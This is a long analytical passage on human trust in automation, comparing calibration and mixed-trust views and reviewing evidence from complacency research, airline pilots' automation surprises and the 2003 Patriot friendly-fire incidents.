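In *Measures for explainable AI*, Hoffman and his co-authors reject the metaphor of calibration, for which they cite Lee and See. They object that it assumes trust is "a single state" that develops toward "some single stable and ideal value". They think people's trust is instead mixed and can break down rapidly under time pressure or after a conspicuous error.

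This mostly misrepresents what Lee and See wrote. Functional specificity allows a person to have many levels of trust in one machine at once, and temporal specificity allows each level to change by the minute. Lee and See cite experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers. If the customs officer puts the aid at 95% on routine parcels and 60% on unusual ones, Lee and See would count this as calibrated trust with good specificity.

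The calibration view also describes that officer more neatly than the language of trust and mistrust does, because it uses levels of trust and needs no line between the two attitudes. It is odd to say that the officer mistrusts an aid they expect to be right 60% of the time. The aid isn't good enough for someone who is right 85% of the time.

The objection has more force against the diagram and how researchers can use it. The diagram has one axis for trust and one for capability, but does not represent the task. The Air Force paper's prediction about calibration likewise concerns users' trust "toward the system". A researcher who compares one overall trust rating with one overall accuracy figure assumes that trust is a single state with one ideal value. The officer who trusts the aid at 91.5% would pass that test but still lose 25 parcels.

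The two sides largely agree on what trust should be like. Both think it should differ between tasks when the machine's competence does, so matching trust to competence on each task results in mixed trust. Both also accept that low trust can be correct. They differ more on how people behave. Hoffman and his co-authors claim that mixed trust is the norm, whereas Lee and See think that the functional specificity of trust depends on operators' goals and the information in front of them.

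They also disagree about whether a level of trust, however specific, captures everything that matters. An officer with what Hoffman calls default trust and one with expert trust could both consider the aid 60% reliable on unusual parcels, and their trust could have the same calibration, resolution and specificity. The difference between them could matter when a new kind of parcel arrives, because the expert may have some idea of why the aid fails.

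## The view that trust explains little about reliance

Sceptics doubt that trust has much influence on how people rely on machines. Some also doubt that words such as "trust" and "complacency" can explain behaviour at all. On the calibration view, by contrast, trust connects the machine's performance to what the person does. Lee and See trace this idea to Thomas Sheridan, who suggested in the 1970s that trust may mediate how people rely on machines, just as it mediates how they rely on each other.

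### How often a good monitor should look

The dispute began with complacency, which in human factors usually means being so confident in automation that one stops checking it properly. In an influential experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They noticed about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. People who had only the gauges to watch noticed nearly all of them.

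In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that missed faults do not prove complacency, since even an optimal monitor will miss some. An investigator who calls an operator complacent must therefore show that the operator looked less often than an optimal monitor would have. Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame the word implies. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their view that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

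A small calculation shows why their standard matters. Let c be the cost of one look at a gauge, λ the number of faults per minute, and d the cost of each minute that a fault goes unnoticed. An operator who looks every n minutes will notice a fault n/2 minutes after it starts, on average. The cost per minute is then:

K(n) = c/n + λdn/2

This is lowest when n = √(2c/λd). If a fault occurs once every 1,000 minutes, and a minute of unnoticed fault is 20 times as bad as having to look once, the best interval is ten minutes. One fault in ten will then go unnoticed for more than nine minutes. An inquiry into one of those faults would find that the gauge had shown it for over nine minutes without the operator looking, even though the operator was monitoring perfectly. If the machine became four times as reliable, the best interval would double, so looking less often can be the right response to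 a more reliable machine.

In practice, operators and investigators rarely know these quantities. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, a page on an aviation safety site, describes the best rate of checking as very difficult to define rigorously when a person supervises automation. Whether people detect a signal also depends on how much it stands out and how much evidence they want before they act, so investigators cannot infer from a missed signal how often someone looked.

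*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addressed this challenge by assigning a penalty to how people divide their attention in a flight simulation. Unlike in the calculation above, the best strategy in this model was the same however reliable the automation was, so the standard depends on how one models the job. When applied to earlier data, the model gave a higher penalty to the monitoring of people whose automation had constant, high reliability. A higher penalty doesn't necessarily indicate complacency, because people can also incur one by looking at one gauge too often, which takes attention from the others.

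Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used a task with a clearer standard. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults, and the researchers recorded how much information each person checked to verify its diagnoses. Participants checked too little, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked least. This is good evidence of insufficient checking, although skipping a check may still be a sensible trade between effort and risk.

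### Whether the labels explain anything

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) objected more broadly to folk models, everyday ideas that researchers treat as scientific explanations. Their main example was complacency. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts. In their view, folk models are also hard to falsify and are easily extended to situations they were never meant to cover.

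SKYbrary lists labels that writers have equated with complacency, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction and a "low index of suspicion", but none of them describes a mechanism. If investigators say that a controller missed an aircraft through complacency, and their only evidence of complacency is that the controller missed it, they have renamed the event without explaining why it happened.

Such a label can be applied widely, as it has been on Britain's railways. When the Rail Accident Investigation Branch examined accidents and incidents involving track workers dating back to 2005, it found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them, more than any other factor, Aerossurance reports. Complacency may be a real common cause, or the category may be broad enough to fit almost any accident. In a near miss at a site near Doncaster in 2015, a team walked back along a line with trains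 running because they had done so earlier that day without trouble. Describing what the team had learned from experience is more useful than calling them complacent, because it helps identify what to change.

Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to pay less attention to uncertain states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens took this as an attack on trust, mental workload and situation awareness (roughly, a person's grasp of what is going on). In a 2008 reply, they pointed to a large body of experiments on all three constructs. They argued that researchers can measure them through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, that they differ from performance itself, and that claims about them are falsifiable. They also complained that the critics had caricatured their framework for designing automation as "abracadabra".

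The reply is right about falsifiability, at least for trust. The prediction that people will rely more on machines they rate as more trustworthy can fail, and sometimes does. Sceptics therefore have difficulty arguing both that trust ratings fail to predict reliance and that theories of trust are immune to evidence, since such a failure is evidence against a theory of trust. The objection about relabelling is stronger when investigators infer a state of mind from an accident alone.

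### Attention instead of attitude

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of experiments, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), explains complacency more specifically, by how people allocate attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as in the 1993 simulation, where people missed few faults if they had nothing else to do. The review extends this explanation to automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or fail to act because the aid gave no warning.

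They found complacency among experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. This suggests that over-reliance does not come only from a beginner's faith in computers, since experience should cure that. Ordinary practice with a good machine may even increase over-reliance, because it mostly consists of watching the machine succeed. However, when Bahner and colleagues exposed some participants to rare failures of the aid during training, those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though this did not eliminate over-reliance.

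This matters for mixed trust because an expert may know exactly where a machine fails and trust it less there, yet be too busy with something else to check those parts more closely, and so miss a failure.

Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, also called this account circular, because it links complacency to attention and to a loss of situation awareness, and an investigator could use each to prove the others. This criticism is fair if the only evidence is a missed fault, but much weaker if researchers record what people look at, or which readings they check, before anything goes wrong.

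### Whether ratings predict actions

The sceptics and their critics can settle part of this dispute by asking people how far they trust a machine and then watching what they do. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, show that researchers often fail to distinguish trust from reliance. An experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews found that explanations increased trust, while one on university admissions found no effect. But the first measured "trust" as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine, and the second measured it with a questionnaire.

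A common measure of reliance for numerical estimates is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a customs officer values a parcel at £100, the aid suggests £200 and the officer settles on £150, the officer has given the aid's suggestion a weight of 0.5. This calculation does not require the officer to have any particular feeling about the aid.

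Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, contrasts "perceived" trust, which people report, with "demonstrated" trust, which their actions show. In the "trust fall game", participants get to know a machine, then choose whether to rely on its answers or solve each problem themselves. Miller reports that people's ratings do not correspond with their actions in experiments. This is useful evidence, but calling the choice "demonstrated trust" obscures the question of whether trust explains reliance, because if relying on a machine counts as trusting it, trust predicts reliance by definition.

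Scharowski and colleagues cite an experiment that supports the sceptics, in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them (Dzindolet and co-authors, 2003). They also cite a 2020 study of people supervising robot swarms that supports the opposing view. In that study, trust mediated the effect of reliability on reliance, meaning that more reliable automation increased trust, which in turn went with more reliance. Such mediation is hard to prove, because an operator who notices an error may both lower their trust rating and take over, without the lower rating causing the takeover.

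Colleen Patton and Wickens reviewed the wider evidence in *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024), which uses "dependence" to mean reliance. Across people, the average correlation between the two was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, increasing it raised trust ratings about twice as fast as it raised dependence. Wickens had defended trust in 2008 with two co-authors, so it is harder to dismiss the result as a sceptic's choice of studies.

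The finding is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict reliance from a single questionnaire. It does not show that trust has no effect, partly because unreliable measures weaken correlations:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.6. If the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and the measure of reliance, based on a handful of choices, has a reliability of only 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.38.

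A correlation across people does not test whether each person relies more on the machine for the tasks where they trust it more. Suppose one customs officer rates an aid at 6 out of 7 on routine parcels and 4 on unusual ones, while a colleague rates it at 4 and 2. Both follow it only on routine parcels. Comparing the two officers suggests that trust is irrelevant, because their overall ratings differ but their behaviour is the same. Testing the mixed-trust claim requires comparing each officer's own ratings for the two kinds of parcel, which in this case suggests that trust predicts reliance perfectly.

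Time-series studies give better evidence on whether trust affects reliance, because they follow the same operators over time. The strongest evidence that it does comes from models like Lee and Moray's, which explained most of the variance in reliance. But those models also used operators' confidence in their own skill and their previous use of the automation, so trust alone doesn't account for all the variance they explained.

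Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, question what separates a 5 from a 6 on a seven-point trust scale, and whether that gap equals the one between 4 and 5. They also doubt that a designer could make much use of the ratings, even if one version of a system scored higher than another.

### Reliance without trust, and refusal despite it

Other influences on reliance are easy to list, and Parasuraman and Riley warned in 1997 that trust, workload and risk interact in ways that make the use of automation difficult to predict. A simple rule shows how. Let P be the chance, in the person's opinion, that the machine is right, and S the chance that the person's own answer would be right. L is the loss from an error, e the extra effort of doing the task by hand, and b the extra blame or punishment for overriding the machine. The person does best to rely on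 the machine when:

(S − P)L < e + b

Suppose the officer thinks the aid has a 60% chance of classifying an unusual parcel correctly, and that they have an 85% chance themselves. If an error adds 20 minutes of work, following the aid adds an expected five minutes compared with the officer's own judgement. If classifying the parcel by hand takes six minutes, the officer saves time by following an aid they consider less accurate than themselves. If it takes two minutes, they should override the aid. Their trust is the same in both cases. Heavy workload and time pressure make each minute more valuable, and so make reliance more attractive.

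Blame can encourage or discourage reliance. An order to follow the machine makes b so large that P hardly matters, so the Patriot crews' orders need as much attention as their attitudes. Liability can make b negative. Suppose an employer punishes mistakes made with the aid but forgives mistakes made without it. On a routine parcel, where the officer trusts the aid at 95%, relying on it saves six minutes of work and the equivalent of two minutes in expected errors. If the added blame matters more to the officer than those eight minutes, they will refuse the aid's help even though they trust it more than themselves.

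People can also depend on a machine without having any attitude toward it. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) discusses the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which software pushed the aircraft into a dive. The manufacturer had not told pilots or airlines that the software existed. Pilots cannot trust or mistrust software they don't know exists, so a measure of their trust in it would not have explained their dependence on it.

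Under the rule, trust can still affect reliance, because a change in P can change the decision when the other terms stay the same. Experimenters usually try to keep workload and consequences constant, which makes an effect of trust easiest to detect. At work these vary from hour to hour, so trust may matter less there than in the laboratory, even if people think in the same way.

Surveys show a gap between trust in AI and its use. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicole Gillespie, Steven Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. So at least about 20% of all respondents used it regularly without being willing to trust it.

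When people report using AI regularly but trusting it little, convenience or pressure from employers may matter more than trust. Mixed trust could produce the same result if the survey did not ask about trust in the specific tasks people use AI for. Someone who lets a chatbot polish emails but would never ask it about a medicine might report regular use and little trust. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask about trust in each task separately, then observe whether people rely on AI for it.

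### What the mixed-trust claim would lose

If the sceptics are right only that trust has a weak influence on reliance, the mixed-trust claim could still be true. Operators' trust might be as mixed as Hoffman and his co-authors think, while workload and orders determined what they did. The claim would then describe operators' opinions accurately but would not help predict accidents. Such a weak influence would also undermine the model in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, in which explanations improve performance partly by producing appropriate trust. An explanation could correct a user's trust on every task without changing their reliance. Researchers would do better to measure reliance directly, or to study how useful an explanation is and whether people can criticise the system's output, as Benk and colleagues suggest.

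The stronger sceptical view, that trust is only a folk label, would weaken the claim more. "Justified mistrust" would be a judgement researchers make after learning how the machine performed, and "undoubtedly the norm" would be untestable. Experiments don't support so strong a view, because trust ratings respond to a machine's reliability. Mixed trust also avoids part of Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism, because it divides one broad attitude into separate expectations about separate tasks. But if those expectations didn't predict what operators do on each task, the claim would be reduced to the nearly trivial one that people use machines for some jobs and not for others.

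## What studies of airline pilots found about cockpit automation

Airline pilots are a good group in which to look for mixed trust because they work every day with a machine that has many functions, and they can often choose which ones to use. *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997), the handbook chapter that Hoffman and colleagues cite for their claim, came out of a NASA-funded research programme on these pilots. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998), a final report to NASA, summarises the programme's findings.

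### How flight modes work

Most of the early studies concern the Boeing 737-300 or 757. Both have "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace many of the mechanical dials. Pilots direct the automatic flight system in two ways. They can dial a target heading, speed or altitude into the mode control panel, then press a button to make the aircraft follow it. They can also use the keyboard and small screen of the control display unit to enter a whole route with altitudes and speeds, which a flight management computer then follows.

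A mode is a setting that determines what the system controls and the targets it is set to reach or hold. In Level Change mode, the aircraft climbs or descends to the altitude set on the panel. In Vertical Speed mode, it holds the rate of climb or descent the pilot dialled in. In Vertical Navigation mode, or VNAV, the computer calculates a vertical path from the flight plan typed into it and flies that path without further commands. Separate modes govern thrust, direction and height, so several operate at once. A typical airliner has about 25 modes, according to a 2004 report by Boeing researchers that the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quoted.

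Modes can also change without a command. When a climbing aircraft reaches its target altitude, the system switches from climbing to holding that altitude. If a pilot in Vertical Speed mode selects too steep a climb, the aircraft slows down, and the system changes to Level Change to keep the speed safe. Small labels on the pilots' displays show which modes are active. Mode awareness means knowing which mode the system is in, what it is doing and what it will do next.

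### From a pilot's input to a steep descent

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) describe a flight that a 737-300 pilot reported to them. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet and typed that altitude into the computer. Air traffic control then told them to level off at 29,000 feet. They did, but left the cruise altitude in the computer at 31,000 feet.

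Later the crew approached the point where the vertical navigation system (VNAV) was due to begin the descent. The autopilot, the automatic throttles and VNAV were all on, and the display showed the descent point, but the aircraft stayed level after reaching it. Its speed dropped from 280 to 190 knots before the crew worked out that the old cruise altitude was the cause.

By then the aircraft was well past the descent point and above the path the computer had calculated. When the crew started the descent, the computer commanded a descent of 6,000 feet per minute to regain the path. The speed rose to the aircraft's limit, and the descent set off an air traffic control alert.

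The pilots were wrong about the data in the computer, and nothing in the report indicates that any equipment broke. VNAV could have flown a normal descent with the correct cruise altitude. The crew might have had good reason to trust it for descents in general, but their trust in it for this descent was unjustified.

Woods and Sarter trace automation surprises to an earlier gap between what the crew think they have set the system to do and what it will do. They found that crews generally notice the gap from the aircraft's behaviour, such as flying past the descent point, rather than from the displays. This leaves less time to recover.

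Most surprises end harmlessly, but occasionally a series of small errors and misunderstandings between crew and automation turns a minor problem into an accident. Woods and Sarter call this a "going sour" accident. They think such accidents are rare because several things have to go wrong together and pilots' skill usually stops the sequence.

### How often pilots reported surprises

The first large body of evidence came from *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989), a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. Wiener asked pilots how far they agreed with 36 statements about the aircraft and its automation. Among those with more than a year on the 757, about 55% agreed that the automation still surprised them, but only about 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. At least a third of these pilots therefore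 reported surprises without agreeing that they had gaps in their knowledge.

The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, errors and ability to manage the flight. In a conference presentation, *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener added that the equipment worked "as advertised" and that many pilots worried about becoming complacent. These mixed attitudes do not necessarily show mixed trust in the automation, because a pilot who fears becoming complacent may doubt their own vigilance more than the machine.

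Sarter and Woods followed this up by asking pilots to describe specific surprises. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes and features they did not understand. Surprises were less common among pilots who had flown another glass-cockpit aircraft before (42%, against 72% of the others), although that group had only 19 pilots. The percentages are less useful than the descriptions, because 85% of the pilots did not reply and those with a surprise to describe were probably more likely to reply.

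Fifty-four reports were about rejected data entries, which occurred largely because the airline was using three versions of the software that needed different formats. Another 38 were about how VNAV calculates and follows its path. In 25 of these, pilots could not picture the path well enough to anticipate what the aircraft would do, and in nine the aircraft had not started down at the descent point. A further 28 were about mode changes the pilot had not commanded, most often from Vertical Speed to Level Change.

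Eleven reports dealt with the flight director, a set of bars on the attitude display that show the pilot how to steer. Pilots wrote that the bars sometimes indicated a pitch that seemed wrong or needlessly abrupt, and some said they had lost confidence in the bars as a result. This is the clearest sign of mixed trust in the survey, because the complaint was about one function. But Sarter and Woods did not count how many pilots had lost confidence, or ask whether those pilots still trusted everything else.

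Nearly a decade after Wiener's study, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward surveyed Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at another large US airline for *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, using 15 of Wiener's statements and one new one. They distributed 2,909 questionnaires and received 562 usable replies. Pilots rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement that the automation still surprised them averaged 3.37, and the statement that it helped them do their job averaged 3.84, the highest of all. Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft reported fewer surprises and were more comfortable with automation in general.

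Hutchins and his co-authors also found that the main difference among the pilots, which explained 28% of the variation, was between those who were comfortable with automation and those who were not. This looks like a general attitude toward automation, which would weaken the mixed-trust claim if it explained most of the variation in trust. However, the statements were about automation as a whole, so pilots had little opportunity to express different attitudes to different functions.

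The next pattern explained 11%. Pilots who scored high on it tended to agree that automation kept them ahead of the aircraft, but also that it surprised them and that they misunderstood some of its modes. The researchers named the pattern after "magic", a word they had heard pilots use for automation that works well for reasons the pilots do not know. Such a pilot can expect automation to work well without being able to tell when it will not.

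### What pilots did not know

Surveys can reveal only the gaps in understanding that pilots know they have. Sarter and Woods therefore watched ten crews train for the 737-300 over 15 simulator sessions. Pilots soon learned the basic procedures, but even near the end of training many could not explain how the parts of the system worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttles did during a normal takeoff but be unable to apply this knowledge to an aborted one.

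In their next study, Sarter and Woods had 20 pilots each fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. They designed the flight around problems they had found in the earlier studies. Fourteen of the pilots had flown glass-cockpit aircraft for an average of about 1,000 hours, and the other six were finishing their training. An instructor acted as both co-pilot and air traffic controller, while an observer recorded what the pilots did and asked questions during quiet periods.

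Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. Unusual situations were much harder. Before takeoff, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on. Below 64 knots, a pilot who pulls the throttles back must also disconnect the automatic system, or it will push them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 didn't mention disconnecting it. One of the four who did thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

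Some pilots would also have struggled to take control from the automation during a landing. The researchers asked the pilots how they would leave Approach mode, which guides the aircraft down to the runway, if air traffic control suddenly needed them to turn. Only three pilots knew all three ways to leave the mode, and seven knew none. The researchers then cut off the radio signal that gives the correct angle of descent. The signal's indications disappeared from a display the pilots were looking at, but some took several minutes to notice.

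"I never knew that I did not know this", one pilot commented afterwards. Sarter and Woods see some evidence that pilots overestimate how well they understand the system, because the simulator revealed more problems than the surveys suggested. However, the surveys involved different people, and the researchers had chosen situations likely to expose gaps. The results show that experienced pilots can have serious gaps in their understanding, but not how often these matter on an ordinary flight.

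In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe analysed answers from a larger group of 178 airline pilots. Each pilot explained three of the five events in the table, in which the automation had worked properly but the aircraft had done something unexpected.

| What the aircraft did | Pilots who gave only correct explanations |
|---|---|
| Overshot the radio beam that marks the line of the runway, after a sharp turn | 83% |
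| Kept climbing after the pilot selected a lower altitude | 49% |
| Flew straight on after takeoff when the pilot selected a turn | 48% |
| Did not join the approach to a newly assigned runway | 29% |
| Missed altitude limits during a programmed descent | 21% |

The overshoot is easy to explain because a pilot flying by hand can make the same mistake. The last two events depend on calculations inside the flight management computer that the pilot cannot see. For example, the computer stores each approach as a route to a particular runway. Changing the runway can leave a gap between the old route and the new approach, and the aircraft may then continue on its last heading. If the pilot makes the change before a point that both approaches share, there is no gap. The pilot therefore sees the same action work at some times and fail at others, and has some reason to mistrust the automation in late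 runway changes even without knowing the cause.

Pilots with more flying hours or more experience of automation did not give better explanations of what the automation does. Hutchins and colleagues had found that pilots with more experience of automation were more comfortable with it. If both results hold for pilots in general, experience of automation may increase pilots' trust in it without improving their ability to explain it.

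### Three conditions that make surprises likely

Woods and Sarter found that automation is most likely to surprise pilots when three conditions occur together: the system acts without an immediate instruction, the pilot does not fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

Pilots are ready for the aircraft to respond just after they press a button, but the change from Vertical Speed to Level Change comes later, when they may be busy with something else. A pilot who knows the rule can still predict the change. In the simulator study, however, five of the 14 experienced pilots and all six trainees could not say what would happen if they selected too steep a climb. A pilot who doesn't predict the change has to notice it on the display, where a new label appears, briefly surrounded by a green box. Boeing's researchers found that pilots miss 30–40%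 of such changes.

A simple formula shows why the combination matters. Let N be the number of changes that the system makes during a flight without an immediate instruction, k the share of them that the pilot predicts, and d the share of the others that the pilot notices on the display before the aircraft does anything unexpected. Then:

Surprises per flight = N(1 − k)(1 − d)

Suppose a flight has ten such changes, and the pilot notices 65% of the unpredicted ones on the display. A pilot who predicts 99% of the changes will be surprised about once in 29 flights, and one who predicts 90% will be surprised about once in three. Better displays would help both pilots, which is one reason Woods and Sarter want designers to make automation's current and future activity easier to see.

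In practice, k and d are not independent. A pilot who does not understand a mode may not know which label to look for or what it means. Weak feedback also makes it harder for pilots to learn from experience, so gaps in understanding can last for years. Pilots can often get by with the few methods they know well, which gives them less reason to learn the others.

### Persisting with a mode and avoiding one

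Woods and Sarter heard of many incidents in which pilots kept trying to make a mode do what they wanted when they should have switched to a simpler mode or flown by hand. One explanation was that the system had not done what it was supposed to do, so the pilot kept trying to make it follow the program. This over-reliance does not necessarily come from great trust in the machine, because the pilot already knows that something is wrong and may just believe that one more entry will fix it.

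Woods and Sarter report training managers' statements about cockpit automation. In one statement, the most important thing to learn is "when to click it off". In others, "we don't use those features or capabilities" and the airline has handled a problem "with a policy". Some airlines taught only a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. Woods and Sarter paraphrased these statements from conversations and did not count them, so they show that such practices existed but not how common they were.

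A pilot may avoid a function without mistrusting it, because the airline forbids it or training never covered it. A pilot who cannot predict what VNAV will do after a sudden change of plan may also be right to choose a simpler mode.

Sarter and Woods recorded which controls the 20 pilots in the simulator study chose first for three tasks:

| Task | Experienced pilots | Pilots finishing training |
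|---|---|---|
| Follow a radio course away from the airport at low altitude | 93% used the mode control panel | 83% programmed the computer |
| Climb to 5,000 feet with a speed limit | 79% used the panel | 100% used the panel |
| Descend from 29,000 feet to avoid traffic | 79% programmed the computer | 83% used the panel |

In Sarter and Woods's data, most of the newly trained pilots chose the simpler panel for two of the three tasks, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that these pilots tended to always use the highest level of automation. The experienced pilots' choices make more sense. They mostly used the panel when flying near the ground, where it let them keep their heads up, and programmed the computer at high altitude, where they had time.

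These pilots relied on different functions in different situations. The experienced pilots said they based their choice in the high-altitude descent on the time available and the difficulty of keeping track of targets when switching modes. They did not mention doubts about the system's reliability. This fits the sceptics' view that people's use of a machine can vary a great deal for reasons other than trust.

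Pilots also thought of the panel and the computer as separate systems, although engineers had designed them as one. They spoke of "escaping" to the panel when programming the computer became too complicated or time was short. Sarter and Woods therefore warn that questions about attitudes to cockpit automation in general are ambiguous, because pilots may have different parts of it in mind. The warning applies to many of Wiener's statements.

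### What can be inferred about trust

Neither Wiener's statements nor the studies by Sarter and Woods measured trust directly, but a surprise reveals a mistaken expectation. The crew who flew past their descent point had expected VNAV to begin the descent and left it to do so, which is trust in one function for one task.

But the number of surprises does not measure how much pilots trust the automation. A crew who mistrust VNAV because they expect it to descend too early will still be surprised if it does not descend at all. Another crew may mistrust it so much that they check every entry and find the wrong cruise altitude in time to avoid a surprise. A study that collects only surprises will miss that crew's mistrust.

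De Boer and Dekker (2017) asked about trust in *Models of Automation Surprise*, using a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. De Boer and Hurts had analysed the same survey in *Automation surprise* to find out how common surprises were. The pilots had about three a year on average, or roughly one in 110 flights, based on the median of 28 flights a month. About one surprise in ten put the aircraft into an undesired state, so a pilot could expect an event worth reporting about once every three years. Pilots therefore have few opportunities to learn from surprises, especially about any one function.

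De Boer and Dekker asked the pilots to rate how their latest surprise had changed their trust in the system, from 1 (no change) to 6 (much less trust). Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 106 (59%) reported no change, and only 17 (9%) chose 4 or higher. The scale had no option for increased trust, which a pilot might feel after recovering easily and learning how the system works.

They interpret this as evidence against Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency, in which even one contradictory experience may greatly reduce trust. The evidence is weak, because "may" allows for exceptions and 41% of the pilots reported some loss of trust. Many of the surprises may also have been too small to affect trust. One pilot described how the aircraft can turn back towards the start of an approach after the crew program a new one. The pilot knew why this happened and was surprised for only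 a fraction of a second.

Pilots could choose several causes, and 63% named a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker interpret this mostly as pilots not understanding the system, because real malfunctions are rare in aviation. That may be right, but the pilots themselves reported malfunctions. If 63% blamed a malfunction and 59% did not lose trust, at least a fifth of the pilots must have done both.

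Mixed trust could explain this. A pilot might blame one function and lose trust in it, but still answer "no change" when asked about the whole system. It is equally possible that these pilots already expected occasional faults, so one more did not change their trust. The two explanations cannot be separated with a single question about "the system". Follow-up questions about the function that caused the surprise and about one that was not involved could have separated them.

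De Boer and Dekker also play down excessive trust as a cause because it made up only 12% of the answers. Pilots named 315 causes for 180 events, and 38 of those causes were too much trust or complacency, so pilots blamed these in 21% of events. The 63% for malfunctions must be a share of events, because 63% of the 315 causes would be more than the 180 events. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

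The most direct evidence for mixed trust comes from pilots' comments published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2010). Pilots reported trusting the automation less, and monitoring it more closely, when they thought errors were likely. Many said mode changes were a frequent source of error. One described "treating the automation like a bad copilot" during these changes, and several said the active modes aloud to help keep track of them. The comments do not show what share of pilots felt this way, or whether they behaved in the cockpit as they described.

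Pilots differ in how consistently they check the automation. Bhana (2010), in *By the Book*, asked 276 US airline pilots how often they deliberately checked the automation mode after a runway change or another event that required reprogramming. Just over half (54%) said they did so at least 86% of the time, while 14% said they did so no more than 45% of the time. Even if pilots generally mistrust automation during such changes, they do not always check it.

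Mauro and colleagues came closest to measuring trust in separate systems. Besides asking pilots to explain surprises, they asked how reliable and predictable various parts of an aircraft were. On average, pilots rated hydraulics highest, followed by engines, electrical systems, navigation systems, the flight management system and, last, the crew. The pilots therefore distinguished between systems, as the mixed-trust claim predicts. But a pilot who rates the flight management system below the hydraulics may still trust both, and the study did not ask about separate functions such as VNAV. Because the crew ranked lowest, even pilots who doubted the flight management system may have thought it more reliable than the people supervising it.

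## What the Patriot friendly-fire incidents showed

The US Army's Patriot missile batteries use radar and computers to find aircraft and missiles, classify them and guide interceptors to the hostile ones. In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot crews had less freedom than airline pilots, who can usually switch off a function they doubt and fly by hand. The Army had also taught the crews not to doubt their equipment. *Myths of Automation, Part 2*, a 2014 column by Hoffman and colleagues, uses Patriot to show what can happen when an army adds automation without preparing people to oversee it. John Hawley, a co-author and engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, helped to investigate the incidents.

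US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the column counts all nine as successes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, judged that eight were successes and the ninth was probably one. The other two engagements destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, lists 12 engagements, three of them friendly fire. In one of the three, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after the battery's radar locked on to the aircraft. Patriot launched nothing in that incident, so leaving it out gives 11, a better total for judging Patriot's launches.

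Two of the 11 launches were wrong, or 18%. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only one aircraft for every 20,500 flights. The share of wrong launches was still high because real targets were so rare. Parasuraman and Riley described this problem of false alarms when hazards are rare. Patriot was nearly always right about friendly aircraft, but its reports of a target still deserved some doubt.

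### How the two aircraft came to be shot down

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the accident. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, when a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, was heading straight at them.

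The computer recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path and partly by their failure to answer an IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft did not answer the signal, most likely because its IFF equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery could not try a second, unencrypted type of signal because it did not have the codes. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

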